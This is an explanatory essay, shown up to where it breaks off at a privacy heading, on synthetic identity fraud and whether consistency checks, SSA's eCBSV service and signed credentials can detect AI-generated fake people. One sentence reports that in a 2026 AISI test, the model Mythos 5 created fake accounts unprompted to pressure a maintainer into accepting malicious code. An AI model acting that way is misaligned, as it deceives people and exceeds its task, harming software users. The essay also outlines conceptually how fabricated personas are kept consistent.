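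A business may overlook a small error in the name or address. FINTRAC's example is a file for "Jon Doe" of "123 Fintrac Road" when the customer is John Doe of 123 Fintrac Street. A wrong birth year is much more likely to count as a mismatch, in which case the business would have to use another bureau's file or a different method. This fits the Fellegi-Sunter weights, in which a birth date counts for more than a surname or postcode.

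The rule also requires the business to search for the file itself at the time of the check, rather than accept a copy from the customer. The business cannot be the source of either of the two tradelines, since it would then be relying on its own earlier decision to accept the customer. These conditions make the file hard to forge, but they do not help when a synthetic customer has a genuine file. Cook and Gutierrez say that most US banks identify new customers with the personal details in credit files alone, and that those files contain plenty of synthetic identities. A synthetic customer who had paid two lenders on time for three years could also meet the Canadian test, although that is a long and fairly expensive wait.

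Canadian businesses can also use what FINTRAC calls the dual-process method. They need two separate reliable sources, and each must confirm a different one of these:

- the person's name and address
- the person's name and date of birth
- the person's name and the fact that they have a deposit, card or loan account with a financial institution.

A credit file used as one of the two sources needs to be only six months old, so the second source in effect replaces two and a half years of history. Whether it is an adequate substitute depends on how independent the two sources are.

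FINTRAC does not allow social media, the customer, or the business doing the check as a source for the dual-process method. McKinsey and the Boston Fed both count social media as part of a real person's trail, and McKinsey recommends it to online banks in particular. I think FINTRAC's rule is better, because anyone can create a social-media account and decide what it contains. Checking social media may help a bank spot a careless fabricator, but an account is one of the first things a careful one would prepare. However, the method accepts scans and photographs of statements and letters, which are also much easier to fake than a record the business looks up itself.

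### Tests on invented people

A better way to measure detection is to submit applications for invented people and see whether they are accepted. For *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) applied to the health insurance marketplace, where people buy subsidised insurance, in the names of 20 fictitious people. They submitted four of these applications in October 2024, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued.

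Two of the four applied through the marketplace's website, which asks applicants questions based on their credit reports. Both failed, as GAO had expected, because they had no credit reports. But the website then allowed them to send in identity documents. GAO sent fictitious ones, and the marketplace let both applications go ahead.

The other two applied by phone through insurance brokers. Nobody asked for proof of identity, but the brokers' software reported that it could not verify the Social Security numbers. The brokers rang the marketplace's call centre, which helped them submit the applications anyway. In one of these cases, the marketplace later wrote that it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents GAO had never sent.

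All four got fully subsidised insurance for the rest of 2024. Of the 20 applicants for 2025, 18 still had subsidised insurance that September, which cost the government more than $10,000 a month.

These results reflect worse on the marketplace than on the idea of checking histories. Both applicants who were asked about their credit history failed the questions, and the software detected both false numbers the brokers entered. The failures came afterwards, in how the marketplace handled people who had not passed. It needs an alternative check for real people without credit reports, but that alternative was easier to fool than the original. McKinsey's plan has the same weakness, since it sends people with low scores to further checks and depends on those checks being good.

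The sample is tiny, and GAO warns against generalising from it to all enrolments. It also provides no evidence about prepared fabricators, because GAO had not tried to build up credit histories for its fictitious people. These were the shallow identities that, on this view, should fail.

### Vendors' figures

Companies that sell fraud detection report bigger numbers, but these are harder to interpret. In the most widely repeated one, ID Analytics found that fraud models built for ordinary identity theft missed 85% to 95% of applicants the company considered potentially synthetic. The Federal Reserve included the figure in its 2019 paper.

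The word "potentially" matters because some of the applicants ID Analytics suspected may have been real people. Suppose it suspected 100 applicants and an older model flagged 10 of them. The older model missed 90% of the suspects, but if 40 of the suspects were real people, it was right not to flag most of those 40. The figure shows that the two methods disagree, and it would be a true miss rate only if ID Analytics were always right. The older models probably did perform badly, because they looked for thieves in a hurry, and fraudsters who use synthetic identities are patient. That is a reason to try another method, but it does not show that checking depth and consistency would work better.

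A TransUnion figure in the same paper has a similar problem. Lenders wrote off fewer than 30% of the accounts that TransUnion considered likely to be synthetic. The Federal Reserve concludes that the rest were behaving like normal customers for the time being, but some of them may have been real customers whom TransUnion misclassified.

The boldest claim came from Socure's white paper, which uses data up to late 2022. In it, Cook and Gutierrez predicted that industry and government could eradicate synthetic fraud "completely by 2026". To achieve this, companies would have to train their staff, stop synthetic identities from opening accounts, share confirmed cases with one another and treat invented people differently from real people who had altered their details. Cook and Gutierrez also wanted action on credit bureaus creating files from mere inquiries. They said the latest models had already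 overcome many of the problems with false positives and no longer caused needless trouble for young people, immigrants and others with few records.

By late 2026 the prediction had clearly failed. In mid-2026, TransUnion still put US lenders' exposure at $2.4 billion. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* describes synthetic identity fraud as the world's fastest-growing type of fraud in 2025, up eight-fold from 2024. Cook and Gutierrez could reply that the industry never met their conditions, and that they wrote just as generative AI was becoming widely available.

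The eight-fold increase comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Evolving Threats Beneath The Surface* (2026), a report by another company that sells fraud detection. LexisNexis asks its clients to classify the fraud they find, and the share they labelled as synthetic identity theft rose from 1.4% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. A larger share of reported fraud does not show that the checks have stopped working.

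That share can rise for several reasons. Suppose that companies report 100 synthetic identities one year and 800 the next:

- Attempts may have risen from 1,000 to 8,000, while the companies went on catching 10% of them.
- Attempts may have stayed at 1,000, while the companies went from catching 10% to catching 80%.
- The companies may have caught 800 of 1,000 in both years, but called only 100 of them synthetic in the first year.

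In the first case, the checks are equally poor in both years; in the second, they improve enormously; and in the third, they are equally good in both years. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many synthetic identities the companies missed or mislabelled, but LexisNexis can count only those its clients recognised. Socure's figures on attempts have the same limitation, because Cook and Gutierrez used the company's own fraud score to decide what counted as an attempt.

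Some signs suggest that labelling and a change in the kind of business affected both the 11% and the increase. LexisNexis notes that its clients define types of fraud differently. It links much of the growth in Latin America to newly regulated online gambling, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026), the press release for the report, says that synthetic identities made up 48.3% of the fraud reported there. Some people lie about their age to gambling sites, and under Good Practice Guide 45, a false date of birth makes an identity synthetic even if all the other details are correct. If many of LexisNexis's clients classify fraud this way, part of the increase has little to do with invented people.

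The evidence is also mixed on whether fraudsters now find invented people more or less useful. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports Socure research suggesting that offenders are using genuine identities to get past traditional checks, as we would expect if invented histories had become harder to pass off. But in the LexisNexis data, the theft of real identities fell to about 6% of reported fraud while synthetic identities rose.

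## The case that AI-generated histories defeat the checks

Keeping a false life story consistent used to take a lot of work. Someone who had invented our 34-year-old applicant needed a pay stub that matched the job on her form, an electricity bill for the place where she supposedly lived that month, and answers that fitted both. A bank that compared enough of these details had a good chance of finding a mistake. Those who think AI has defeated the checks argue that banks had this chance because the details were hard to keep consistent, and that AI now makes this easy.

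Suppose an invented life involves 200 separate statements of fact, such as dates, addresses and employers. A fabricator who gets each one right 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting all 200 right. At 99.99% accuracy, the chance rises to 98%.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) makes the argument in general terms. Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, worries less about single forgeries than about "credible witnesses", accounts that "appear consistent across time, platforms, and modalities" (text, images, audio and video). Anyone who looks up such a person will find several pieces of evidence that support one another but all come from the same author.

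Ferrara's explanation is largely economic. Banks, courts and newspapers designed their procedures for a world in which "certain proofs were costly to fabricate and therefore informative". A utility bill was decent evidence because most real applicants had one and most fabricators could not make a convincing one. Once anyone can make a convincing bill, fabricated applicants produce them as often as real applicants, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and the bank learns nothing from the bill. Low costs also let fabricators try many versions until one works.

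In the Federal Reserve's example of such a correction, the software changes the birth year to make an applicant younger, because a lender is unlikely to approve a 70-year-old whose credit history has only just begun. The age now fits the credit file, but the file is as short as before. The change also puts the synthetic identity among real young people, from whom lenders expect little history, so a lender that wants to catch it has to demand more from all young applicants.

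*AI Fraudsters Are Building the Perfect Fake Borrower*, an article from the payments news site PYMNTS, goes further and argues that "more data may simply create more convincing illusions". Lenders have assumed that more data brings more certainty because fraudsters eventually give themselves away through inconsistency. The article is right only about data that the fabricator can supply. In the earlier calculation, ten more sources that confirmed real and fabricated people equally often left the odds unchanged. The article has no figures on how many invented borrowers get past lenders' checks.

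The Federal Reserve also still recommends the checks. The same fact sheet that describes the 70-year-old advises using AI to look for an established history of credit, utility payments and phone numbers.

### How a generated persona stays coherent

In this research, a persona is an invented person with a life story. If a language model writes each of the persona's documents from scratch, they will probably soon contradict each other, because nothing forces the second account of the persona's career to match the first. Writers of long-running television series have the same problem, and many keep a "bible" of facts about the characters.

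A persona needs something similar. Her author, whether a person or a program, keeps a master record of facts, takes the details of every document or post from it, and checks the results for contradictions. The record also has to track changes over time. If she moves house in March, her April bills need the new address, but her January bills must keep the old one.

Selvam and Ghosh used a research program called ProfileFoundry to generate 100,000 imaginary adults. In rough outline, the program first determines who lives in each household, then gives each person an age. Age limits education (nobody has a bachelor's degree before 21 or a doctorate before 25), education limits the jobs a person can have, and the job sets the salary range.

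The program settles each person's present first, then writes their past by working backwards from the current address and job, so the latest move always leads to the person's current home. It then checks the links between people as well as the facts about each one. All 49,072 links between spouses in the data run both ways, and none of the roughly 709,000 events happens before the person's birth.

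ProfileFoundry does all this with fixed rules, so this kind of coherence does not depend on generative AI. Generative AI adds the ability to turn a table of facts into natural-looking letters, photographs, posts and conversation.

A generator can also imitate some of the irregularities in real people's histories. ProfileFoundry excludes impossible combinations but deliberately keeps rare ones, such as a person with a doctorate in a job that doesn't require one. McKinsey suggests that a wholly invented person may look too consistent. Checking for this will therefore catch some careless fabricators, but not those who add a plausible number of irregularities.

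### Experiments on generated people

Language models do much worse when they have no facts to work from. Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHIA*, wanted personas that could stand in for people in social surveys, and measured how often the life stories contradicted themselves. They compared three sets:

| Who wrote the personas, and from what | Share with a contradiction | Average contradictions per persona |
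|---|---|---|
| A language model, without a real person's history | 63% | 0.96 |
| A language model, from a real person's social-media posts | 18% | 0.22 |
| People | 4% | 0.05 |

For the middle set, the team collected posts from users of the social network Bluesky who had written between 100 and 1,000 posts over two years, then removed names, links and contact details. A language model turned each user's posts into a first-person life story, and another model checked for contradictions. The team chose the second model from three candidates because it agreed best with human judges on a sample.

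One of the fully invented personas remembered *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* as films from around the same time, although they came out thirty years apart. Other cases are less clear. One persona was born into a wealthy family but wanted to help immigrant parents with their living expenses. The team marked this as a contradiction too, but families can lose money, so a few of these contradictions might not be real.

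The judge found no contradiction in 37% of the fully invented personas, and a fabricator may need only one good persona, whereas a survey researcher needs thousands. The contradictions in the other 63% are some evidence that the checks work, especially since these were single life stories, far shorter than the trail of records a bank might examine. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than today's, and the experiment did not have them correct their mistakes.

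The difference between 63% and 18% is probably more important. The model that worked from real posts made far fewer mistakes even though it was smaller, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against 70 billion for the one that invented freely. The two methods differ in other ways, but we would expect this result if having facts to follow matters more than model size. The 4% for human writers is less informative because their personas were typically about five short sentences, which leaves little room for contradictions.

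A life story built from a store of facts can still be hard to believe. Chen and Kumar (2026), in *Synonymix*, broke 30 model-written life stories into linked facts, merged these into one network, and made new people by following paths through it. On average, a new person drew on 29 of the 30 originals, and the largest contribution from any one original was about 13%. Chen and Kumar warn that this method can produce improbable people, such as a chronically ill 90-year-old who enjoys tennis, but they do not count how often it does. A search for contradictions might well miss such a person, because the combination is possible.

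These experiments measured whether generated people were coherent, not whether a bank clerk or a program could tell them from real ones. Rahimzadeh and colleagues came closest to testing that by having language models answer opinion surveys in character and comparing the results with real Americans' answers. One of their measures, Cronbach's alpha, is higher when answers to related questions correlate more strongly. In a 2018 survey, it was 0.39 for the personas based on real posts and 0.78 for the real respondents. Although most of these personas had no contradictions in their life stories, their opinions were less consistent with one another than real people's.

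ProfileFoundry has a comparable flaw. Selvam and Ghosh compared its people with official figures for age, education and marital status in five countries, and measured the gap for the worst-fitting group in each characteristic. Their target was an average gap of no more than 7 percentage points in every country, but the averages ranged from 7.4 to 8.9. In both studies, the difference shows up only across a whole population, so a bank that examines one applicant at a time would not see it.

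### A research centre and seven journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two propaganda campaigns, one run from Russia and one from Iran, in which invented people dealt with real organisations. Both groups used OpenAI's ChatGPT, so the company could see some of the preparation as well as the results.

The Russian operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center through an invented person named Mia Clark. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used Clark's name to hire, pay and direct researchers. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center. The researchers apparently did not know they were working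 for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published seems to have been the researchers' original work.

This front was probably harder to detect than anything a model could write, because anyone who phoned a researcher would have reached a real person who could honestly say that the center employed them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, quotes OpenAI calling it "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" that the company had disrupted in two and a half years.

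AI played a smaller part in it than one might expect. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts of fake audio recordings, but the center's credibility came largely from its staff.

The Iranian campaign is closer to Ferrara's credible witnesses. Its operators invented seven journalists and, between July 2025 and October 2026, got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, describes how they used ChatGPT to tailor articles to each outlet's guidelines, write covering emails to editors, and write a professional biography for one of the seven, "Michael Harrison". Harrison had accounts on Medium, X and Facebook, and another of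 the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had accounts on four social networks. An editor who searched for either name might have found earlier articles, a biography and several profiles that agreed with one another.

The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, published a column by Hoskins. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, received the column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. He trusted PeaceVoice and thought the column suited the paper's readers, so he did not check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice did not know that Hoskins was invented either. Daily Kos, which also published articles from the campaign, pointed out that they appeared in a section where users can publish without the editing that staff writers get.

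These cases show how an invented person can acquire a record in someone else's publication, but they are weak evidence that AI can beat a careful check, because the Star did not make one. Once the column was in print, however, it could help persuade the next editor, much as a lender's first approval helps a synthetic customer with the next lender. (A later section looks at invented experts in the press and at how such confirmations build on each other.)

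Some records that the operators did not write were less helpful to them. Hoskins was supposed to be an American freelance writer, but the social networks' own information about the accounts pointed to Iran. When the campaign began publishing more in March 2026, the earliest article that OpenAI found under any of the seven names was only about eight months old. Such a short history would not prove much about a new writer, but it should raise questions about one who claimed a long career.

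The same happened with the International Burke Institute, a fake Israeli think tank from an earlier Russian operation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the Wayback Machine, an independent archive of web pages, showed nothing from the institute before October 2025. Some of the researchers the institute named also said they had no connection with it.

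OpenAI concluded that the Russian and Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier. It rated them 5 and 4 on a six-point scale. These scores are unusually high, but they measure a campaign's reach, not whether its invented people would pass a consistency check.

A person may not always have to start such a deception. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test described by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake accounts without instructions to do so, in order to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. No real-world harm resulted.

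### Records the fabricator does not control

The main objection to this view is that making an applicant's own material consistent does not add a matching record to anyone else's database. A model can write a pay stub that fits the applicant's form, bank statement and social-media profile, but the employer's payroll will not list the applicant. A bank that asks the employer directly will find this out.

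GAO's test of the health insurance marketplace fits this objection well. Checks against outside records caught the fictitious applicants, but forged documents then got both online applications through.

The evidence for the pessimistic view mostly concerns records that the fabricator can write:

| Evidence | Kind of record | Who supplies the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments by Rahimzadeh and colleagues, Chen and Kumar, and Selvam and Ghosh | Life stories and data files | The person running the program |
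| The Federal Reserve's examples of forged bills and pay stubs | Documents sent with an application | The applicant |
| The Iranian personas' profiles | Social-media accounts | The operators |
| The Iranian personas' articles | Other people's publications | The operators, with an editor's approval |
| The Russian-run center's research | Articles by real staff | The staff, under the operators' direction |

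None of these shows a model adding a false entry to a credit bureau's files, an employer's payroll or a government register, but they confirm that agreement among an applicant's own documents deserves very little weight. This is a serious practical problem because many organisations accept such documents, and even Canada's dual-process method allows them.

The earlier odds calculation shows roughly how much AI-generated histories would weaken a bank's checks. When every fake was crude, five confirmations raised the odds that an applicant was real to about 183,000 to 1. Suppose that three of the five checks only look at documents or profiles supplied by the applicant, and that AI-generated fakes now pass them as often as real people do. The other two search their own records and are as hard to fool as before. Five confirmations would then give odds of about 2,000 to 1.

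That is still strong evidence, but easier fabrication can also lower the odds that an applicant is real before any checks are run. The Federal Reserve expects AI to let fraudsters send applications to many institutions at once. If 1 applicant in 5 were fabricated instead of 1 in 100, the same five confirmations would give odds of only 81 to 1 that an applicant is real. So a bank's checks could become less reliable even if the two sources that search their own records never got worse.

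Defenders of the pessimistic view can also partly answer the objection by pointing out that some outside databases record whatever a customer does, so a fabricator can add to them without breaking in. The Federal Reserve describes AI tools that carry out transactions at several institutions, imitate normal spending and adjust after a fraud alert. Like the credit files described earlier, the resulting records accurately show account activity, but the customer does not exist.

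AI makes this much less work. If maintaining one invented customer by hand took an hour a month, maintaining 100 for three years would take 3,600 hours, and software could save most of that time. The fabricator would still have to make the payments and wait. A credit file opened today could not meet Canada's three-year rule until late 2029, unless the fabricator attached the identity to an older history.

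## The case for relying on issuers' records and signed credentials

A fabricator who pays an invented customer's bills for three years may create a credit file that satisfies Canada's rule. But the payments don't change the records of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which will still list the customer's number under someone else's name or not at all. A third view is therefore that a bank should worry less about how much history applicants have and check with the body that issued their identity. On this view, one answer from the issuer counts for more than agreement among many secondary records, and a valid digital signature counts for more than a document that only looks genuine.

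The earlier odds calculation supports the first of these claims. It showed that one source that rarely confirms fake identities is stronger evidence than any number of sources that confirm fake and real identities equally often. An issuer is likely to confirm few fakes because nobody can add to its records just by behaving like a customer. A lender's inquiry about someone may lead a credit bureau to open a file, but a bank's inquiry about a Social Security number does not lead SSA to issue it.

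### Asking the Social Security Administration

In 2018 Congress told SSA to let banks check applicants' details electronically, and in June 2020 the agency launched the electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification service, or eCBSV. Our 34-year-old applicant gives written consent, which can be done by ticking a box on the bank's website. The bank, or a company acting for it, then sends SSA her full name, date of birth and Social Security number. SSA compares them with its master file of everyone who has a number. It answers "yes" if all three match and "no" otherwise, and adds a warning if its records list the number's holder as dead.

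Checking a name, birth date and Social Security number against the Social Security Administration's (SSA) records is a good test for the usual American synthetic identity, which combines a child's number with an invented adult's name. The credit bureau may have a long file under that combination, but SSA has the child's name and birth date, so it should report that the details don't match.

A "yes" means only that the three details belong together in SSA's file. SSA's *User Agreement*, which every company using the service must sign, states that a match does not prove a person's identity. It also forbids users to advertise the service as identity verification or to claim that it will eliminate synthetic identity fraud. An impersonator who has stolen a real woman's details will get a "yes" as easily as she would. The impersonator can also give consent in her name, because whoever fills in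 the form can tick the box and SSA does not confirm that person's identity before answering. SSA also does not check the address or phone number on the application, although these determine where the bank will send the card.

### Why banks use the service so little

In November 2020, SSA projected that users would make 1.1 billion checks in fiscal year 2021. GAO found that they made 76.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about 7% of that projection. GAO interviewed 16 companies, including some that had decided not to use the service. Most considered it valuable because the answers came from an authoritative source, but 15 of the 16 complained about the fees.

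The law makes users cover the full cost of eCBSV, so when fewer companies than expected signed up, SSA charged each of them more. A company that wanted 7 million checks a year would have paid $276,500 under the December 2019 prices and $4.5 million under the July 2023 prices. One company told GAO that it could validate the same kind of information with products such as credit reports for about half the price. Several had cut back, mainly by using eCBSV only for riskier customers or products. Cost can therefore lead a bank to return to the secondary records that proponents of this view consider inferior.

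Eight companies complained about SSA's consent requirement. The consent must use SSA's own wording and name the bank that will receive the answer, which is awkward for a shop offering store cards at the till, or for a car dealer who does not yet know which lender will make the loan. SSA defended the requirement by saying that people cannot choose whether to be in its records, so it has to be strict about who learns what is in them.

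The service has since become cheaper. Under SSA's *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025), 7 million checks cost about $3.2 million a year. Even so, the notice projected 68 million checks a year, fewer than in 2023. In January 2026, SSA gave GAO a plan to open the service to organisations outside finance by June. But the eligibility rules on SSA's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* page still cover only financial institutions and companies working for them.

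### What a "no" means

Ten of the companies GAO interviewed complained that a bare "no" told them too little. It might indicate fraud, a typing error or a recent marriage. The best public figures on how often each of these happens come from SentiLink, a company that sells both access to eCBSV and its own fraud scores. Eckerle (2023), in *When Failing an eCBSV Verification Isn't Indicative of Risk*, reports that 7.7% of checks failed, a figure that came from SSA. SentiLink judged that 41% of the failures were fraud and that 46% were honest people whose details nearly matched SSA's. For every 100,000 checks, that gives:

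| Result | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 92,300 |
| "No", judged to be fraud | 3,157 |
| "No", judged to be an honest near-match | 3,542 |
| "No", other cases | 1,001 |

A bank that rejected everyone with a "no" would turn away more honest applicants than fraudsters.

Nicknames cause little trouble. When the Social Security number, birth date and surname all matched exactly, 99% of applications passed, so a William who applies as Bill should be fine. Surname changes cause more trouble. SentiLink surveyed 244 women and found that 90% of those who changed their name when they married had told SSA, most of them within a month. Women who changed their name after a divorce were slower, and 29% of them had taken at least a year or still had not told SSA. If our applicant recently went back to her maiden name, she could get a "no" even though every detail on her form is correct.

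The fraud cases also vary. Many involve real people who give their own name and birth date with a false number, often to hide a bankruptcy, while others involve wholly invented identities. Eckerle adds teenagers who pretend to be adults, and people who enter their own name with their spouse's number, usually without meaning any harm.

SentiLink used its own fraud score to decide which failures were fraud, and concluded that banks need a score like SentiLink's to interpret a "no". The conclusion may well be right, but the 41% and 46% figures depend on how accurate that score is, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Repayment records provide some outside support. Among applicants SentiLink considered honest, those who had failed the eCBSV check defaulted slightly less often than those who had passed.

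The figures also give a rough idea of how strongly a "yes" indicates that a person exists. If nearly all the applicants who passed were real, then about 95% or 96% of real applicants get a "yes". The share may be higher among ordinary applicants, since some banks submit only the risky ones. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that the person exists by about 95 if 1 fabricated identity in 100 also gets one, but by only 9.5 if 1 in 10 does. The share of fabricated identities that get a "yes" matters more than any of the other numbers, but Eckerle gives no estimate of it, and SentiLink could hardly have counted fakes that satisfied both SSA and its own score.

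### Should the bank know which detail failed?

In 2024, GAO asked SSA officials about naming the detail that did not match, which would help honest applicants. The officials rejected the idea, partly because SSA's matching tolerates some common typing errors, and fraudsters who learned more about how it worked could adjust false details until they got a "yes". They also feared disclosing too much about the people in the file, and thought banks would make inconsistent decisions, with one accepting a wrong birth date and another refusing it. SSA gives the same kind of answer in more than 3,500 other data exchanges, so it expected many other organisations to ask for the same information.

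SSA changed its position within a year. Its March press release, *Social Security Announces Cost Reduction and Enhancements Plan* (2025), promised more informative answers. Since 31 May 2025, each "no" has come with a list of the details that did not match.

The officials are worried about a form of what security specialists call data washing, in which fraudsters clean up stolen or false details until they no longer raise suspicion. The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues require organisations that check identities to stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details an outside source has confirmed, but leave the method to each organisation.

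A separate answer for each of an applicant's details makes them much easier to guess. By comparison, a combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, and a thief who learns only that a guess was wrong may have to try nearly all of them. If the lock also shows which dials are wrong, ten tries are always enough. An applicant's details are not random digits, and a bank should notice far fewer than ten attempts, but the same principle applies.

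SSA tried to keep the benefit without this drawback by telling the bank, but not the applicant, which detail failed. Its agreement now forbids users to pass this on to applicants. SSA's *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*, a filing with the White House budget office, acknowledges that the fuller answers increase the risk of disclosure and lists this ban among the safeguards. It also cites GAO's audit as a reason for giving fuller answers. GAO had reported that companies wanted more detail, but none of its seven recommendations was to provide it.

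There is a reasonable case for each choice. A bank that receives only a "no" has to treat the 3,542 honest near-matches and the 3,157 frauds the same way until it investigates further. If it knows that only the surname failed to match, it can consider a recent marriage or divorce. A number that belongs to someone else is more worrying. *eCBSV is Giving Us More Data* (Kratovil, 2025), also from SentiLink, makes this argument for the new answers.

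A bank can unintentionally reveal which detail failed its check. If it asks our applicant for her marriage certificate, she can guess that the problem is her name, and so could a fabricator. The bank could avoid this by asking everyone who fails the check to review all three details and by limiting how often they can try again, but a fabricator can also apply to a second bank. Meanwhile, an honest applicant may have to correct a mistake that the bank has identified but is not allowed to point out.

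The 2025 arrangement seems better than the bare "no", because there are many honest near-matches and the bank has other ways to limit guessing. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether this is right. The same revision of the agreement forbids users to publish any analysis or research about the answers they receive, so SentiLink would probably break the agreement if it repeated its 2023 study today. SSA's new performance measures, as GAO describes them, include uptime, response times, costs and the number of checks. None measures how much synthetic identity fraud the service prevents, although preventing it is the service's legal purpose.

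### How a signed credential works

eCBSV requires the bank to contact the issuer about each applicant. A signed credential lets the applicant carry the issuer's answer with her, in a form the bank can check for itself. Suppose a state licensing office gives our applicant a mobile driving licence, which is a driving licence stored on her phone:

1. The office checks who she is, as it would for a plastic licence. Her phone creates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays in a protected part of the phone and a public key that it sends to the office.
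2. The office puts her name, birth date, photograph and public key into a record and signs it with the office's own private key. The signature is calculated from the exact contents of the record, so changing one digit of her birth date would make it invalid.
3. When she applies to the bank (the "relying party"), the bank sends her phone a random number. She unlocks the phone, which signs the number with her private key and sends it back with her licence details.
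4. The bank uses the office's published key to check the signature on the record, and her public key to check the signature on the random number. It also checks that the licence has not expired and that the office has not revoked it.

The signature on the record shows that the details came from the licensing office. The signature on the random number shows that the applicant has the phone itself, not just a copy of the record. Because the number is new each time, nobody can save her reply and reuse it.

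She also does not have to reveal every detail. For a mobile driving licence, the office calculates a short code from each detail and signs the list of codes. If she shows only her birth date, the bank can recalculate that code and find it on the signed list without seeing her address.

Issuers need to be able to revoke credentials because phones get stolen and offices make mistakes. The bank could ask the office about each licence, but the office would then learn where its drivers bank. Issuers can avoid this by publishing a list of revoked credentials that anyone can download, or by making credentials expire after a few days or weeks and replacing them automatically.

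Digital signatures are a strong defence against easy forgery. A forger can use a generative model to produce a flawless picture of a driving licence, but the picture does not help them produce a valid signature. They will still fail the bank's check as long as the signature method is sound and the office keeps its private key secret. Temoshok and colleagues require a digital signature from the issuer for "superior" evidence, their highest grade.

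### Licences, wallets and personhood credentials in 2026

More than a dozen US states issue mobile driving licences, and airport security staff accept many of them. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds signed credentials such as proof of identity, licences and diplomas. Banks and some other businesses have another year before they must accept it. Using a wallet is voluntary, and the regulation forbids disadvantaging people who choose not to use one.

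Personhood credentials are at a much earlier stage. In 2024, researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations proposed a credential that would prove only that its holder is a real person. An issuer would give each person at most one, and the holder could use it on many websites without the websites or the issuer being able to link the visits. The best-known similar project is World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which scans people's irises to check that they have not signed up before. Regulators in several countries, including Spain, have ordered it to stop scanning, at least temporarily, over privacy concerns.

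A personhood credential omits, by design, the holder's name and birth date, which a bank is legally required to know. Someone could therefore use their own credential and give an invented name, but only once at each bank, which would make it much harder to run accounts for hundreds of invented customers.

### When the issuer is wrong

A signature shows who made a statement, but not whether the statement is true. If the licensing office accepts a forged birth certificate, it will issue a valid licence in the name of someone who doesn't exist, and every check in the list above will succeed. Generative AI can make forged certificates more convincing, so some of the fraud that signatures prevent at banks may move to the offices that issue credentials.

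An issuer is usually better placed than a bank to resist synthetic identities and impersonation, because it can ask the registry of births directly and insist on seeing the applicant in person. Temoshok and colleagues give their "superior" grade only to signed credentials whose issuer has confirmed the person's physical existence in a session with a member of staff. They also require safeguards against staff who collude with applicants. But an issuer's mistake does more damage than a bank's, since every organisation that trusts the credential repeats it.

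Issuers also make honest errors, and SSA's file had many. SSA's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026), a press release from October, announced that the agency had corrected nearly 15% of all active Social Security numbers since the start of 2025. About 25 million of the corrections do not affect eCBSV, because they filled in missing citizenship information, which the service does not check. But SSA also added 17 million missing dates of death. Before then, a fraudster using one of those dead people's details could have got a "yes" without the warning. The opposite error, marking a living person as dead, would make an honest applicant look like a fraudster. Robles (2026), in *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files*, reports that at least one group has raised concerns about the clean-up.

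The master file also has problems with entity resolution. SSA sometimes links two numbers because it believes they belong to the same person, but its inspector general found cases where they belonged to different people. SSA's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* shows that in February 2026 the agency had still not carried out a 2024 recommendation to find and separate all such records. The inspector general suggested a program that compares names, birth dates, birthplaces and parents' names, much as a bank does when it matches records from several sources.

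SSA's file is still much harder for a fabricator to influence than a credit file. But a bank should not treat SSA's answers as certain, and it could reasonably recheck a "no" when the applicant has an old, consistent history.

### People without credentials

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of real applicants can present a signed credential, and that only 5 in 1,000 fabricated applicants can, because they deceived an issuer. If the starting odds that an applicant is real are 99 to 1, a valid credential raises them to nearly 12,000 to 1. For applicants without a credential, the odds fall only to about 40 to 1, because 40% of real applicants don't have one either.

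A credential is therefore excellent evidence when an applicant has one, but the lack of one proves very little. A bank that insisted on credentials would reject 40% of its honest applicants. If it offered another route, nearly all the fabricated applicants would take it, so the bank's security would depend mostly on that route, which may be easier to fool, as in GAO's test of the health insurance marketplace. Consistency checks therefore remain important even in a country with good credentials, because they are among the checks a bank can use on applicants without them.

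The same problem arises between countries. eCBSV covers only people with US Social Security numbers. Eckerle mentions that some honest failures come from people who have applied with a taxpayer number instead, which the US tax authority issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. A recent immigrant may have an excellent record with the government of her previous country that an American bank has no means of checking. Some countries have no electronic service to ask, and hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity from any government. (How often checks reject other kinds of honest people is the subject of a later section.)

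### Privacy

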